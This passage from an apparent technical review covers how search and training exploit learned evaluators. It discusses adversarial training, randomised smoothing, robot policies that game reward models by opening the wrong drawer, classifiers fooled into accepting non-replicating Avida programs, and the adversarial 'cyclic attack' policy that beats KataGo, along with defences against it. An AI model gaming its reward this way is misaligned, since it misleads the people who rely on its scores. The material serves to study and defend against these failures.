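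The classifier may also be much less confident in these errors than in its errors on static or scribble. An image counts as a success if "goldfish" is the top label, which with 1,000 classes could happen at a confidence well below 50%. Gibson and colleagues do not report the confidences, so their success rates can't be compared with the 99% results for fooling images. A planner could still choose one of these images, because it picks the option with the highest score, even if that score is low.

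## Classifiers trained against the search

A generator keeps a search close to plausible pictures, but the classifier still mislabels some of them. Engineers can instead train the classifier to resist the search. They can train it on small-perturbation examples before the search begins, or keep retraining it on whatever the search finds.

### Training on the worst small change

Ordinary training lowers the penalty on each picture as it stands. Adversarial training lowers the penalty on the worst nearby version of each picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express this as a min-max problem:

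min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a training picture with label y, and L is the penalty. S is the set of allowed changes, for example all changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 in each colour value. The inner maximum is an attack, which looks for the allowed change δ that gives the highest penalty. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for weights that keep this highest penalty low. Suppose the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct label. If its maximum for a picture is below 0.69, the correct label keeps more than half of the confidence under every allowed change, so no allowed change can make the classifier choose a different label.

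Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the penalty and move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises it.
3. If any value is now further than the limit from its original, move it back to the limit.
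4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then adjust the weights to lower the penalty on the resulting picture.

Training on CIFAR-10 used seven steps of 2 levels each, with a limit of 8 levels. Each weight update needs seven extra gradients, so training takes roughly eight times as much computing as usual. A single large step takes less computing, but networks trained on one-step attacks with a large limit learned to handle only those attacks and had no resistance to PGD.

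PGD could miss a much worse change than the one it finds. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures, and the final penalties for each picture were all similar. This is good evidence that other gradient attacks would rarely find a much worse change than PGD does, though an isolated one could still exist.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
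|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.2% | 6.4% (one-step attack) |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 95.2% | – |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |

For MNIST, each pixel could change by up to 0.3 of the range from black to white. Adversarial training barely reduced ordinary accuracy on these digits. On CIFAR-10 it reduced ordinary accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked pictures. Larger networks did better, which makes sense because the boundary between classes has to avoid a whole box around each picture and not just a point. The smallest networks assigned every picture to the same class.

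Robust training can reduce accuracy more on ImageNet. A robust ResNet-50 from 2019 labelled only 45% of photographs correctly, compared with 57.4% for the much older AlexNet. These figures are from 2017 and 2019, so they are not the limits of what robust training can do now.

### Recognisable pictures from one robust classifier

That ResNet-50 comes from *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019), which used it to make pictures. The search starts from a blurry seed drawn from a normal distribution with the same average and covariance as the target class's training pictures. It then uses gradients to lower the penalty for the target label while staying within a fixed distance of the seed. It uses no generator and no rule that favours smooth images. With an ordinary classifier, this kind of search mostly adds noise, but with the robust one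 it produced pictures that people can recognise as the target class. The paper shows randomly selected examples rather than the best ones.

Adversarial training makes this possible because it penalises a classifier for relying on patterns that a small change can create or remove. In the linear account of blind spots, the training reduces the weights on faint patterns spread over many pixels. A search then has to make large changes to raise the score much, and in these experiments those changes looked like fur, feathers or fins.

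The pictures can look like their class and still score higher than their quality justifies. Their Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier gives confident and varied labels, was 259 on ImageNet, against 233 for the generator BigGAN and 332 for real photographs. But their FID, which compares them with real photographs, was 36.0, far worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their samples are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so the network that computes the Inception Score also labels them confidently.

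A robust classifier may also rely on the wrong part of the picture. Santurkar and colleagues trained one to tell horses from zebras and to resist small changes in every pixel. When they used it to turn one animal into the other, the search changed the background instead of the animal. They suggest training on harder datasets, where the background alone doesn't identify the class.

Santurkar and colleagues also started the search from hand-drawn sketches of animals and got realistic pictures that kept the pose of the sketch. This is encouraging for a drawing agent, but the search could change every pixel. They didn't try a search without gradients or one limited to pen strokes, so it is unclear whether the 2016 agent would have drawn a better meerkat with a robust evaluator.

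### Averaging the score over noise

Randomised smoothing makes a classifier robust in a different way. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier on each copy and averages the results:

smoothed score of x = average of f(x + noise)

Suppose a classifier gives a scribble a confidence of 0.999 for "meerkat". When random noise is added to 20 copies of the scribble, two still score 0.999 and the rest score almost zero. The smoothed confidence is the average over the noisy copies, about 0.10 for the scribble, while a photograph might average 0.90. A search that maximizes the smoothed confidence gains only from patterns that still raise the classifier's confidence after noise is added.

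Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, repeated Santurkar and colleagues' experiment with a smoothed ResNet-50. They started from photographs and let the search move up to an L2 distance of 40, or about 26 levels out of 255 for a typical colour value. The resulting images again resembled the target class, so the effect doesn't depend on adversarial training.

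The pictures often lacked overall coherence. One for "solar dish" contained several overlapping dishes, much as the images evolved in 2015 repeated one element many times. With little noise, the search scattered features of the class over the picture, and with a lot of noise it tended to produce a single object. But more noise makes the classifier less accurate. Smoothing also greatly increases the computation a planner needs. At 20 noisy copies per score, the number Kaur and colleagues used for each gradient, a planner that runs a thousand simulations per move would need 20,000 runs of the network.

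Later work supports a close link between robustness and recognisable gradients. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have gradients that look meaningful to people, which made them significantly more robust. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) derives a similar alignment of gradients from the training objective used for smoothing. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that a robust classifier steers a diffusion model to better images than an ordinary one does. The loss of accuracy may be avoidable for some purposes, since *MAGIC* (2022) used a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against only very small changes, which kept high accuracy and could still synthesise images.

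### Changes that the training did not include

Adversarial training is only meant to make a classifier resist the set S of changes allowed during training. Mądry and colleagues' digit network kept its accuracy up to the training limit of 0.3, but its accuracy fell sharply just above that. The limit can't be raised to cover everything, because once every pixel may change by half of the range, an attacker can turn any digit into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could tell which digit it was. A search for fooling images has no such limit, so it can reach images outside the region that training covered.

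A classifier trained to resist one kind of change may not resist another. Mądry and colleagues trained the digit network against changes that were limited at each pixel, but reported that it also had quite good accuracy under L2 changes as large as 4.5. They measured this with a gradient attack, which the Square Attack later showed can greatly overstate a digit classifier's resistance to L2 changes, so some of this apparent resistance may have been gradient masking.

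Robust training seems to make fooling images harder to reach, since Salvatore and colleagues found that the confident regions of more resistant networks lie further from random noise. It helps less against ordinary-looking pictures of the wrong thing. Gibson and colleagues still found errors in an adversarially trained classifier, such as flower petals labelled "goldfish". The min-max objective doesn't apply to the petal images because they are not slightly altered images of goldfish.

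### A tree search that arranges tangrams

The alternative is to train the classifier on errors after the search finds them. Nguyen and colleagues tried an early version by adding a "fooling image" class, but on digits, the evolutionary search kept finding new fooling images after each round of retraining. *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (Zhao, Niu and colleagues, 2025) makes retraining part of a continuous loop. It searches with Monte Carlo tree search and uses a version of CLIP as the evaluator.

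Their main task is the tangram, a puzzle with seven flat pieces. Given a description such as "perched bird", the program has to arrange all seven into a matching silhouette, with every piece connected and none overlapping. Each move places one piece against a piece already on the board, with corners or edge midpoints aligned and rotations in steps of 45 degrees. A filter removes moves that would cause an immediate overlap. Because geometric rules determine whether a tangram is valid, the program needs CLIP only to evaluate whether it looks like a perched bird.

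Unlike the drawing agent's search, this one uses a network trained on earlier searches to propose promising moves and to predict the final reward, so it doesn't need random rollouts. It also divides its simulations differently at the root of the tree. It draws a shortlist of moves from the network's proposals, then repeatedly tries each remaining move several times and drops the less promising half. With 200 simulations and a shortlist of 16, it would give 3 simulations to each of the 16 moves, 6 to each of the best 8, 12 to each of the best 4 and 25 to each of the last 2. This version is called Gumbel MCTS, after the random noise it uses to draw the shortlist.

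Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on KiloGram, a dataset of thousands of tangrams with human-written descriptions. The fine-tuned model matched new tangrams made by people to descriptions with near-human accuracy. But the search again found arrangements that the model scored highly even though they didn't match their descriptions.

They then alternated three steps:

1. Plan. Run the search with the current networks and collect its moves and finished tangrams.
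2. Improve the search. Train the network that proposes moves on the collected results.
3. Refine the evaluator. Train CLIP to give high scores to tangrams from the dataset and low scores to those from the search.

The third step also includes CLIP's ordinary training task, matching each dataset picture with its own caption, so that it doesn't forget what birds and boats look like. The updates to CLIP are very small. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative Adversarial Gumbel MCTS for Abstract Visual Composition Generation* (2025), explains that such training has difficulty converging and recommends small updates and more simulations.

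The table compares the results on tangrams. FID and precision measure how closely the generated tangrams resemble those in the dataset, and recall measures how much of the dataset's variety they cover. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that makes moves more likely if they led to high rewards. Here it is used without tree search.

| Method | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall | Valid |
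|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the dataset, no search | 22.0 | 0.568 | 0.423 | 86.4% |
| PPO, fixed CLIP | 19.7 | 0.553 | 0.311 | 99.3% |
| PPO, refined CLIP | 18.6 | 0.587 | 0.402 | 99.3% |
| Tree search, fixed CLIP | 22.9 | 0.569 | 0.412 | 98.5% |
| Tree search, refined CLIP | 16.8 | 0.591 | 0.444 | 99.3% |

Tree search against the fixed evaluator produced more valid tangrams than imitation did, but they resembled the dataset no better. The search improved only the part of the task that exact rules govern, not the part that CLIP scored. With the refined evaluator, it improved both.

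Precision and recall are not fully independent of the evaluator, because they use the features of a CLIP model fine-tuned on the same dataset. FID uses a network trained on photographs, so it may not suit tangrams. Five people compared tangrams from the full method with ones from the dataset, 50 pairs each, and preferred the generated one 39.2% of the time. A method as good as the dataset would reach 50%. For a model that imitated the dataset without search, the figure was 4.4%. The comparison is good evidence that the whole system works, but it doesn't show how much the retraining contributed, because the participants saw no tangrams from a search with a fixed CLIP.

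A simpler task gives cleaner evidence because geometry alone determined success. The program had to fit rectangles into a box whose size was given in words. On hard problems, where the rectangles fill at least 70% of the box, refining the evaluator raised PPO's success rate from 13% to 30%. Tree search with refinement reached between 50.5% and 53.5%, depending on the amount of noise. Tree search with a fixed evaluator was not tested on this task.

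Zhao and colleagues do not report how often a new search could still fool the final evaluator. Nguyen and colleagues' digit networks failed that test. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluator is weakly calibrated and prone to overfitting, and suggest combining it with exact rules. Their method takes about two minutes per tangram, compared with about one second for imitation.

### Correct results that count as fakes

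The third step has an awkward feature. It treats everything the search produces as a negative example, including tangrams that match their descriptions perfectly. If training uses equal numbers of tangrams from the dataset and the search, the output that minimises the penalty for a tangram x is

p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_search(x))

where p_data(x) and p_search(x) are the probabilities of drawing x from each source. Suppose a particular swan makes up one in 1,000 of the dataset's examples for "swan" and nine in 1,000 of the search's. The ideal evaluator would give it 0.1, although it is a correct swan. A good swan of a design that nobody had put in the dataset would get zero. And if the search ever reproduced the dataset exactly, every tangram would get 0.5 and the score would be useless for choosing between them.

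In practice the evaluator generalises, so a new swan scores higher because it resembles swans in the dataset. The small updates and the caption task also limit the damage. Recall rose slightly with refinement, so there is no sign that refinement made the tangrams less varied. But recall remained well below precision, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the search settling on a narrow range of designs. Asking people to remove the correct tangrams from the negative examples would avoid the problem but add a lot of work.

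The evaluator also learns only from errors the search has already found, so a different search might find others, as with the fooling-image class. Adversarial training has a similar gap, but its designers at least state in advance which changes to the input it covers.

### SPIRAL and its discriminator

SPIRAL, a painting agent from *Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning* (2018), is closer to the 2016 drawing agent. It controls a real painting program, and its evaluator scores the finished canvas. But the evaluator is a discriminator, a network that trains alongside the agent to distinguish the agent's pictures from those in a dataset. If the agent finds a scribble that scores well, the discriminator is soon trained on many such scribbles labeled "fake" and learns to score them lower.

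*Neural Painters* (2019) lists SPIRAL's datasets as MNIST, Omniglot (handwritten characters) and CelebA (faces). These contain finished pictures, and SPIRAL works out its own strokes, so it doesn't need the recorded pen strokes that Sketch-RNN learned from.

In one test the agent had to copy given pictures. Agents trained with the discriminator ended up with significantly lower pixel-by-pixel distances from the originals than agents trained to minimise that distance. The distance is an obvious reward and can't be fooled, since a distance of zero means a perfect copy. An evaluator can therefore be exact and still be hard to learn from. A discriminator that improves along with the agent may give more useful feedback while the copies are still poor.

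SPIRAL gets its reward only after the last stroke, which makes long drawings difficult to learn. *Unsupervised Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL* (2019) instead rewards each stroke by how much it improves the discriminator's score:

reward for stroke t = D(canvas after stroke t) − D(canvas after stroke t − 1)

The rewards for a whole drawing add up to the final score minus the score of the blank canvas, so the goal is the same, but the agent learns sooner which strokes helped. However, the discriminator has to score half-finished drawings, as the drawing agent's classifier also did after every move.

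### Robots that learn from pictures of success

A robot can use an image classifier to decide whether it has finished a task. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) warn that a robot trained with a fixed classifier can learn to exploit it. They add that it is unclear which images of failure to train the classifier on, because nobody knows in advance what the robot will try.

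Their method, VICE, takes its examples of failure from the robot's own behaviour. The user supplies pictures of the finished task, such as a closed door. Three steps then repeat: the robot acts, the classifier trains to separate the user's pictures from the states the robot visited, and the robot trains to reach states that the classifier accepts. Fu and colleagues report that VICE substantially outperforms reinforcement learning that rewards the robot only on success.

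VICE also labels the robot's successes as negative examples, but it makes an allowance for this. Its classifier has the form

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s))

Here s is the state, a is the action, and π(a|s) is the probability that the robot takes that action in that state. The robot's reward comes from p rather than D. Suppose that, after training, the classifier can't distinguish the robot's behaviour from the user's examples, so D is 0.5 for two actions. If the robot takes one action with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.1, then p is 0.8 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The reward can therefore still be higher for the better action, even though D is the same for both. Zhao and colleagues' evaluator has no such correction.

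The way scores are combined over time also affects how easily a robot can exploit them. In one version of VICE, the goal is for the event to happen at least once. If the classifier wrongly gives every state an independent 1% chance of success, a run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of counting as a success. A robot could then score well by passing through many doubtful states without closing the door.

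### Robots that open the wrong drawer

Developers now train large reward models to score many robot tasks from camera images and a written instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots against two of these models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, without retraining the models. The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The simulator recorded which drawer moved, so the researchers could compare the reward with what happened.

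Before this training, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The table shows the change after training, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own record | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

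A developer who watched only the success rate would have thought the training was working. When the same policies ran on a real robot arm, training with Robometer had raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of 120 trials. Training on the simulator's record left them at 10.0%.

Robometer looked accurate beforehand as well. It scored a random success above a random failure 85.0% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognise. When compared only with wrong-drawer failures, successes scored higher 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Robometer's published training method stops an attempt when Robometer's estimate of success passes 0.6. In one set of drawer attempts, this test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of real successes.

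Luo and colleagues explain the result with the same weighting that describes a search over a generator. Training multiplies each outcome's share by exp(λ·r), where r is the outcome's score. Suppose successes score 0.70, wrong-drawer failures 0.65 and all other failures 0.10.

| λ | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% |
| 1 | 25.2% | 19.6% | 55.2% |
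| 10 | 66.3% | 33.0% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 93.7% | 6.3% | Almost none |

Wrong-drawer failures become more common at first because they score far above the other failures, though still below successes. They decline only when few other failures are left to replace. In reality, scores vary within each group, so the highest-scoring wrong-drawer failures might never disappear.

Luo and colleagues also used this explanation to make a correct prediction on a task where the robot had to stack a particular cube. From scores taken before training, they predicted which of three arrangements Robometer would handle badly. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, but did not raise it in the other two.

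Their repair renders the robot's attempt again with every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, then scores the new images with the same reward model. Opening the upper drawer now earns no reward, because the new images show it closed. This removed nearly all of the increase in wrong-drawer failures and needs no labels. However, someone has to know which kind of error to remove and be able to render the scene without it. The repair wouldn't help with a robot that learned to open the correct drawer but break its handle.

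Neither of the other remedies fits this case well. Adversarial training would not cover a cabinet with the wrong drawer open, because that is an ordinary scene, not a slightly altered picture of success. Retraining on the robot's attempts could work, but if all of them were labeled as failures, the successful ones would train the reward model to give success a lower score.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of models that check robots' work, finds little research on how far a policy can be trained against such a model before the score stops tracking the task. It proposes regularly scoring the robot with a panel of models not used in its training. A robot that has learned only to score well with its own evaluator should then score poorly with the panel. This test is sensible, but it depends on the models making different mistakes. Training against either Robometer or RoboReward-8B led robots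 to open the wrong drawer more often, so a panel that included one of these models might well miss this error in a robot trained against the other.

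## Counting the evaluator's errors in artificial life and Go

Luo and colleagues could count Robometer's errors because a simulator recorded which drawer the robot had opened. Most of the image experiments had no such record. People have to judge whether a scribble looks like a meerkat, and two groups of psychologists disagreed about how to measure those judgements. In artificial life and Go, the evaluator's answers can be checked against whether a program copies itself or who has won under the rules of Go.

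### A search for programs that copy themselves

Avida is a software system in which small computer programs copy themselves and evolve. Each program is a sequence of instructions from a set of 26, so researchers write it as a string of letters. There are 26^9, or about 5.43 trillion, programs of nine instructions. An exhaustive search found that 36,171 of them can start a growing colony, or about one in 150 million. Anyone can therefore check whether a nine-letter program replicates by looking it up.

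Gupta and Adami (2026) used this list in *Can AI Detect Life?* to test whether a classifier can recognise replicators. They matched each replicator with a randomly chosen program that does not replicate, and used 80% of the pairs for training. Their main classifier, a small neural network, classified 99.97% of the test programs correctly. It recognised all 3,618 replicators in the test set and mistook two of the 3,618 other programs for replicators.

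That accuracy depends on half of the test programs being replicators. If the classifier accepts two in every 3,618 non-replicators, it would accept about three billion non-replicators among all nine-letter programs, or about 83,000 for every replicator. Two errors are too few to give a precise rate, but even one-eighth of that rate would leave about 10,000 false replicators for every real one.

Gupta and Adami then looked for programs that the classifier scored highly, using the same kind of hill climb as SPOOF but changing one letter at a time. Half of the 1,560 runs started from random strings and half from one letter repeated nine times. Average confidence was about 80% after 50 queries and 99.7% after 100. By 150 queries, it was 100% to the two decimal places reported. None of the runs found a real replicator.

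Most runs ended three or four letters away from the nearest replicator. By simple counting, at most 0.9% of all nine-letter strings are within three letters of a replicator, and at most 34% are within four. The runs that got within three letters therefore found strings much closer to a replicator than a typical random string is. The final strings also tended to have the same letters in the same positions as real replicators. Gupta and Adami conclude that the classifier had learned a rough pattern but not the exact combinations of letters that make a program work.

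### Seven classifiers and five searches

Gupta and Adami repeated the search on six other kinds of classifier, with 300 queries per run. The table gives the highest confidence reached in each run, averaged over runs, and the share of runs in which the highest-scoring program was a real replicator. The first figure in each pair is for repeated-letter starts and the second is for random starts.

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Confidence | Real replicators |
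|---|---|---|---|
| Main neural network | 99.96% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Logistic regression | 99.96% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Support vector machine (linear) | 99.90% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Transformer | 99.90% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Convolutional network | 99.97% | 76.6% / 100% | 0.5% / 1.0% |
| Boosted trees | 99.94% | 96.6% / 96.6% | 3.1% / 3.6% |
| Random forest | 99.90% | 40.8% / 74.5% | 12.7% / 26.0% |

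The result for logistic regression suggests that the accuracy test was too easy. Logistic regression only adds up a weight for each letter in its position, so it can't represent which letters work together. It still classified 99.96% of the test programs correctly, presumably because random strings rarely have many of the usual letters in the usual places. Robometer passed a similarly easy test, in which most of the failures were obvious.

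Only the random forest found real replicators in more than a few per cent of runs. A random forest averages the scores of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the third letter is w, and scores a program by the share of replicators among the training programs with the same results. Gupta and Adami do not explain why the forest did better, but its structure suggests two reasons.

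The first is that the forest's score changes in steps. If a new letter doesn't change the outcome in any tree, the score stays the same and the search rejects the change. A run can therefore get stuck at low confidence, which would explain the 40.8% average from repeated-letter starts. In those runs the forest was partly resistant to the search because its score provided too little feedback, which doesn't mean the forest had fewer blind spots.

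The second reason is that averaging limits how far strong evidence can make up for weak evidence elsewhere. In logistic regression, a few very favourable letters can outweigh several wrong ones. In a forest, no tree can contribute more than its share, so a score near 1 requires nearly every tree to classify the program as a replicator. The trees test different combinations of letters, and a program that passes almost all of these tests is more likely to work. Boosted trees offer some support for this explanation. They also test letters, but their outputs are added instead of averaged, and the search raised their confidence to 96.6% while rarely finding a replicator.

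The forest was still a poor guide, since even from random starts about three quarters of the runs ended with a program that doesn't replicate. It was nearly certain about the real replicators, but its average confidence in the programs that don't replicate was still about 66%. A search that also accepted changes with no effect on the score would show how much of the forest's advantage came from runs getting stuck.

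Gupta and Adami also tried different searches on the main neural network, again with 300 queries each.

| Search | Confidence, repeated-letter starts | Confidence, random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk, keeping every change | 28.7% | 19.3% |
| Hill climb that sometimes accepts a lower score | 47.0% | 43.1% |
| Evolution, tournament selection | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Evolution, keeping the top fifth | 98.3% | 99.3% |
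| Hill climb, keeping only improvements | 100% | 100% |

None of the five searches found a real replicator, so searches that selected more strongly for confidence gave more misleading results. The random walk ignored the score, and its 19.3% is close to what the test errors predict. At two errors in 3,618, the chance of meeting at least one false replicator in 300 independent tries is about 15%.

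The search for life on other planets motivated the study. Researchers in that field have proposed classifiers that separate biological from non-biological samples with up to about 98% accuracy. These classifiers analyse chemical measurements instead of sequences, and Gupta and Adami concede that their results only suggest a weakness in them. A rock from Mars also hasn't been optimised to raise the classifier's score. The experiment is more direct evidence about a program that designs new replicators by raising a classifier's score, and such a program would have failed every time with the main network.

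### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program, uses a neural network to propose moves and estimate the chance of winning from any position. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, using this estimate as the drawing agent used the classifier's confidence. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

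In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find errors in KataGo's play. Go programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves, but this opponent played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from the moves it made itself. When its tree search simulated KataGo's turns, it sampled the moves from KataGo's own network. Wang and colleagues had to be able to run that network on any position, but they didn't need its weights.

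The opponent's network started with random weights and would have lost every game to the full KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained the opponent against an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved to stronger versions as it improved. They then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

Wang and colleagues' first opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It left a few stones in KataGo's territory, which stopped that territory from counting under the computer rules in use, and KataGo ended the game by passing too early. In a sample of 250 games, the network's estimate of KataGo's chance of winning was always above 99.5% after KataGo's last move, but KataGo won only three. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, this opponent lost every game.

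They repeated the training against the patched program and got an opponent with a different method, now known as the cyclic attack:

1. The opponent places a small group of stones that looks certain to die.
2. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join up into a ring.
3. The opponent gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo fails to save the ring while it still can, and the opponent captures it, usually winning the game.

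A person can easily see the danger and save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it. But KataGo's network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the ring is captured.

The ring itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and changed or moved one or two stones to break it, without affecting which groups were safe or which moves were best. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently.

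The opponent wins despite playing Go badly. It loses to amateurs and ranked at about the level of a novice on a public server. It also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs that it had never played. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the game records and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help against the strongest program then available on the server. So the blind spot is a general pattern that people can exploit, and the attack does not depend on one exact sequence of moves.

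### When more search corrects the error

More search made KataGo harder to beat but didn't stop it from losing. The table shows how often the finished opponent won against KataGo without the passing patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 128 visits is already better than any human. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since each is based on only 50 games, but the fall from 97.3% is clear.

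One test of the extra search used ten positions in which KataGo had played a losing move at 1,600 visits but could still have won. It preferred a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, and eight with 500,000.

Search can correct the error because KataGo's network usually evaluates the position as lost once the capture is very close. A simulation that reaches that point returns a low estimate, which lowers the value of the moves that led there. Simulations that stop earlier return the mistaken estimate of 99%, and the same network also helps choose which moves to explore. KataGo therefore needs enough simulations to reach the capture and outweigh the earlier wrong estimates.

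Each additional move between the mistake and the capture makes this much harder. If KataGo had to consider five replies at each move, a six-move trap would have 15,625 lines of play and an eight-move trap 390,625. The ten positions came from games with an older version of the opponent, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. In those games, KataGo's last chance to escape came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In games that the finished opponent won against ten million visits, the average was 8.4. The average may be higher partly because KataGo would have escaped the shorter traps and won those games, which excludes them from the count. But the finished opponent had also trained against up to 131,072 visits, which would have rewarded it for setting longer traps.

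Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits per move, and gave it a billion visits to find a move that would still win. It chose a losing move in all five.

More queries could not have corrected the artificial-life classifier in this way. Every nine-letter string is already a complete program, so a longer search only finds more programs for the same classifier to score. Checking the list of replicators or running the program in Avida would have exposed the error, but the search did neither. The drawing agent had the same problem, because longer rollouts only produced longer drawings for the same classifier to score. Deeper search corrects an evaluator's error only if it reaches outcomes that the evaluator judges correctly or that fixed rules decide, and gives those outcomes enough weight.

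In artificial life, the search itself exploits the evaluator that is supposed to guide it, so more search makes the result worse, whereas KataGo's search usually improves its play and it is an opponent who exploits the evaluator. Rings like these are very rare in normal games, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used the weakness against KataGo in the three years since its release. KataGo contributes to its defeat by choosing moves that lead to positions its network overrates, but it would seldom meet such positions unless an opponent set them up.

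### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by adding the cyclic attack to its training. They started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further against the new versions, it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

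In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was repeated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest opponent and then trained the opponent against the new KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. David Wu, who created KataGo, had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

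In each case, they trained new opponents against the defended program. The table shows how often the new opponents won. The last column compares the computing used to train each opponent, including the training of earlier opponents it was built on, with the computing used to train the program it attacked.

| Defended program | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Opponent's share of computing |
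|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| The same training, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| The same training, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

All of these opponents used some form of the cyclic attack. Each row has a different opponent, so the rising figures in the first three rows don't show that the extra training made KataGo weaker. The attack on the transformer took less computing than the last row suggests, since most of that computing had gone into the original opponent. Adapting that opponent to the transformer took less computing than training the transformer itself.

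The defences worked against attacks that KataGo had already trained on. After KataGo's developers added positions from two newer opponents to its training, those opponents' win rates fell from 65% to 3% and from 91% to 0%. In the nine-round experiment, the final KataGo usually beat every earlier opponent when it had at least 16 visits. But the new rings differed from the old ones mainly in size and in the shape of the group inside. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, so KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule. The digit networks that Nguyen and colleagues retrained on fooling images failed in much the same way.

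The nine rounds of training also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The original version won 66% of games against the final one when both had 4,096 visits.

Extra search helped KataGo much more against some attacks than others. One new opponent won 81% of games against the nine-round KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another opponent, which did not use rings, led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier position stopped it from recapturing. This worked in 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but this attack also became much less effective as KataGo searched more.

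Tseng and colleagues compared these results with how much extra search KataGo needs to beat a copy of itself that has a fixed number of visits. KataGo needed more extra search to beat the strongest opponents than to beat the copy, although these opponents play ordinary Go very badly. Search was therefore an inefficient way to correct the errors those opponents exploited.

The result for the transformer is good evidence that convolution alone doesn't cause the blind spot. The original opponent won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that learning by self-play causes the blind spot, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never see a ring attacked. They did not test this, and they accept that a much deeper transformer or another design might not have the weakness.

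A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers does look better so far. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested one in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They played 720 games against the original cyclic opponent, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The opponent won 70.4% of games against an ordinary convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. Both networks had learned from the same million human games, so the improvement probably comes from the design.

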